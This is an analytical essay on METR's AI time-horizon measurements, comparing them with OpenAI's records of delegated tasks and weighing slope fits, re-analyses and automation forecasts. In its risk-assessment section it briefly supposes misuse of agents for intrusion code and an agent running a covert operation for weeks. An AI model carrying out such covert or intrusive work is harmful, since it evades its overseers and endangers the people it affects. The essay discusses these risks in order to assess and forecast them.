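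The objection to ECI looks strong for the largest ratios. In November, METR itself measured horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success are roughly a fifth as long, which would make the best measured one about 5.4 hours. That is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, rather than 133 times. This is only a rough check because the one-fifth ratio comes from much older models. Naam's benchmark figure still seems to be several times too high, though even a 27-fold gap is enormous.

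If Anthropic's models are ahead of OpenAI's, that could explain some of the rest. Anthropic publishes no comparable record of delegated tasks, as Naam complains, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance projects. A lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, though, because they compare each company's models with estimates for the same models.

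Impossible tasks affect the 80% horizon even more than the 50% horizon. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 89% of the feasible ones to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, a perfect agent would only just reach 80%, and if slightly more are, no agent could have an 80% horizon of any length. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes may therefore be due as much to impossible tasks as to the agents' limitations.

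### How much the trend depends on the slope

Naam's claim about growth has another weakness, which the rough conversion above shares. METR warned in a January 2026 note that 80% horizons are not fully independent of 50% ones. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately, and better performance on hard tasks can *lower* the 80% horizon.

OpenAI's October figures show how an 80% horizon extrapolated from lower success rates can fall sharply even when agents improve on long tasks and do no worse on shorter ones. A curve fitted to the two bands puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes. If the agents had succeeded on 40% of the four- to eight-hour tasks instead of 35%, and on the same 46% of the shorter ones, the curve would be flatter and would reach 80% at about 2 minutes.

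One way to reduce this problem is to assume that the slope, *b*, is the same in both months and only the agents' ability changes. For OpenAI's data the common slope would be about 0.58, the average of the two. The results for both reliability levels are:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 0.8 hours | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 50% horizon, common slope | 0.6 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
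| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80% horizon, common slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

The same success rates lead to different conclusions depending on the slopes used to fit them. With separate slopes, the 80% horizon has barely moved and Naam looks right. If the fit uses a common slope, performance on real work is improving as fast as performance on METR's benchmark, and the gap isn't growing.

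Some evidence favors the common slope. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to compare METR's original method, which gives each model its own slope, with a version that uses one slope for all models. The shared-slope version predicted held-out results better on 11 of the 12 measures. This may not hold for OpenAI's records, because agents at work in a company may behave differently. But with only two success rates a month, the separate slopes are very uncertain. The doubling time at 50% would have been 3 months if the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 16% instead of 13%, and 8 months if it had been 10%.

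A constant share of impossible tasks has a similar effect. If 20% of the tasks are impossible in both March and October, removing them shortens the 50% doubling time from 5 months to 3.9, because the limit they place on success rates holds an agent back more as it gets closer to that limit.

The comparison at 50% is much better evidence for a large difference in level than for any difference in trend. Naam may still be right about the trend, and OpenAI's record covers only seven months, during which its researchers also changed what they delegated. The slower doubling time in the forecast table is best treated as a possibility nobody has ruled out.

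### The case for parallel trends

METR's own evidence suggests parallel trends. Agents succeeded less often on the messier half of its tasks than on the less messy half, but improved at about the same pace on both. METR has also applied its method to other domains and found similar exponential growth in time horizons, though the horizons themselves differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a twelvefold gap between software tests and delegated research would not be unusual.

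The cross-domain comparison is less independent of METR's chart than it looks. In a discussion at Transformer, a critic of the chart argues that the other benchmarks share its problems: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train hard for all of them. These shared problems make the agreement between the benchmarks weaker evidence, but they are not a reason to expect slower progress on the work that all of the benchmarks leave out.

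In an April study of four measures of progress, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three: ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a set-up that developers have had little reason to train for. This is some evidence that progress can follow a different trend on tasks that developers train for less. But WeirdML is also scored by code, so the result doesn't cover work that is hard to check, and Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

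However, the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen sixteenfold, which is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown in progress outside checkable tasks.

Kwa and colleagues designed their checks to detect large differences in trend, and say the results don't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the full range of a software engineer's work. Such checks could miss the difference between a doubling time of 3.6 months and one of 5 months.

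### What the statistical re-analyses test

Two re-analyses from late 2026 examine METR's estimates more closely, and both leave the exponential growth in place.

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used 228 tasks and 26 models to fit a single flexible curve, the same for all the models, relating human time to difficulty for AI. The curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is not much harder for an agent than a 2-minute one. A model therefore needs far less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

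This affects Naam's comparison more than it affects the twelvefold gap. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes falls in the flat stretch, where a modest gain in ability could more than double it. If OpenAI's tasks behave like METR's, a ratio of 33 or 133 exaggerates how much the agents still have to improve. The twelvefold gap is between horizons of 2.2 and 27 hours, which are both above the flat stretch, though 27 hours is near the limit of what the older suite could cover.

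Models could cross the flat stretch with only small gains in ability, so the rapid growth in horizon during those years is weaker evidence about the pace at longer task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the observed exponential trend, which they describe as entirely empirical, since their fit doesn't use the models' release dates.

METR treats its figure for the time humans take on each task as exact, although the measurements are sparse. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty in the calculation, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

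Applying a factor of 2.3 to the November figures would put the 27-hour horizon between 12 and 62 hours, and the gap between 5-fold and 28-fold. The 13-month delay would change much less, by about four months either way.

One bias could change the trend, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test it. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. If those times were half what an ordinary contractor would need, the 27-hour horizon would become 54 hours, while the one-hour horizon of March 2025 would not change. The horizon would then have doubled 5.8 times over those 20 months instead of 4.8, and the average doubling time would fall from 4.2 months to 3.5.

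Choices in the analysis also now affect the estimates more than they used to. A March note from METR (2026) describes a correction to its curve-fitting that lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on older ones. The correction alone is equivalent to about a month of progress.

For forecasts, the choice of trend line is a bigger problem than any of these. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable statistical models to METR's data from the older suite. All four fit the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. More precise human times would not help much in choosing between them.

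Neither re-analysis tests whether METR's tasks resemble real work. Nguyen and Fithian examine construct validity only in the narrower sense of whether human time tracks difficulty for AI within the suite. ErnestScribbler assesses how well METR measured human times for its existing tasks. A suite could pass both tests and still contain no task with an unclear goal.

### Reading a score when errors have different costs

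A risk assessor deciding what safeguards a model needs and a forecaster predicting when AI will do a month of research should use different numbers, even if they start from the same evidence.

Suppose a forecaster and an assessor both think an agent's true horizon on some kind of work has an 80% chance of being between 2.2 and 27 hours, with equal chances of being above and below that range. The middle of the range on a doubling scale is 7.7 hours, and the forecaster should use that number if errors in either direction are equally bad. For the assessor, underestimating the agent could mean releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards, while overestimating it means some unnecessary precautions and delay. If an underestimate is nine times as bad as an overestimate of the same size, the assessor minimizes expected harm by using 27 hours, which has a 90% chance of being high enough.

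The assessor has another reason to stay close to the benchmark score. Someone who wants to misuse a model can do much of the work that a benchmark author does: choose a clear target, supply the context and write a check. It is easy to verify, for example, whether a piece of code breaks into a computer. A failed attempt also often does the misuser little harm, so they can try again. An agent that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The true chance is lower because attempts at the same task are not independent, as GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many of METR's tasks showed. OpenAI's 46% on delegated work therefore offers little reassurance about tasks of this kind.

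The gap is more relevant to risks that depend on long work in which one mistake can cause failure, such as an agent running a covert operation for weeks. Even for these risks, an assessor needs evidence from that kind of work before lowering the estimate, and a low success rate on a research company's serving code is not a substitute for it.

Forecasters have to decide exactly what they are predicting. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January prediction that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January median, but it comes from new and harder tasks, so nobody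 can say clearly whether the January forecast or the March correction was better.

A time horizon alone is not enough to predict when AI will automate research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates earlier in the same month that Naam argued for moving them later. Their group, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027 and forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. Now every member expects it in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

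Their reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which by their reckoning puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

The two arguments conflict less than their titles suggest. Agents with OpenAI's success rates can still speed up a laboratory a great deal while people catch their failures. But a company can't dismiss its researchers on the strength of those rates, because without people to catch failures, progress depends on the tasks that agents do worst. Those may well be the vague tasks that researchers now keep for themselves. Faster progress on well-specified tasks brings forward the date when a company could do without researchers only if it carries over to the vague ones. Lifland and colleagues' new dates therefore depend more on parallel trends than a forecast of faster research would.

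More of the same data may not quickly show whether OpenAI's 50% horizon is doubling every 3.6 months or every five. If the slope of success against task length stays as it was in October 2026, OpenAI's agents should succeed unaided on about 71% of four- to eight-hour tasks a year later at the faster rate and about 62% at the slower one. A change in which tasks researchers delegate could easily produce a nine-point difference.
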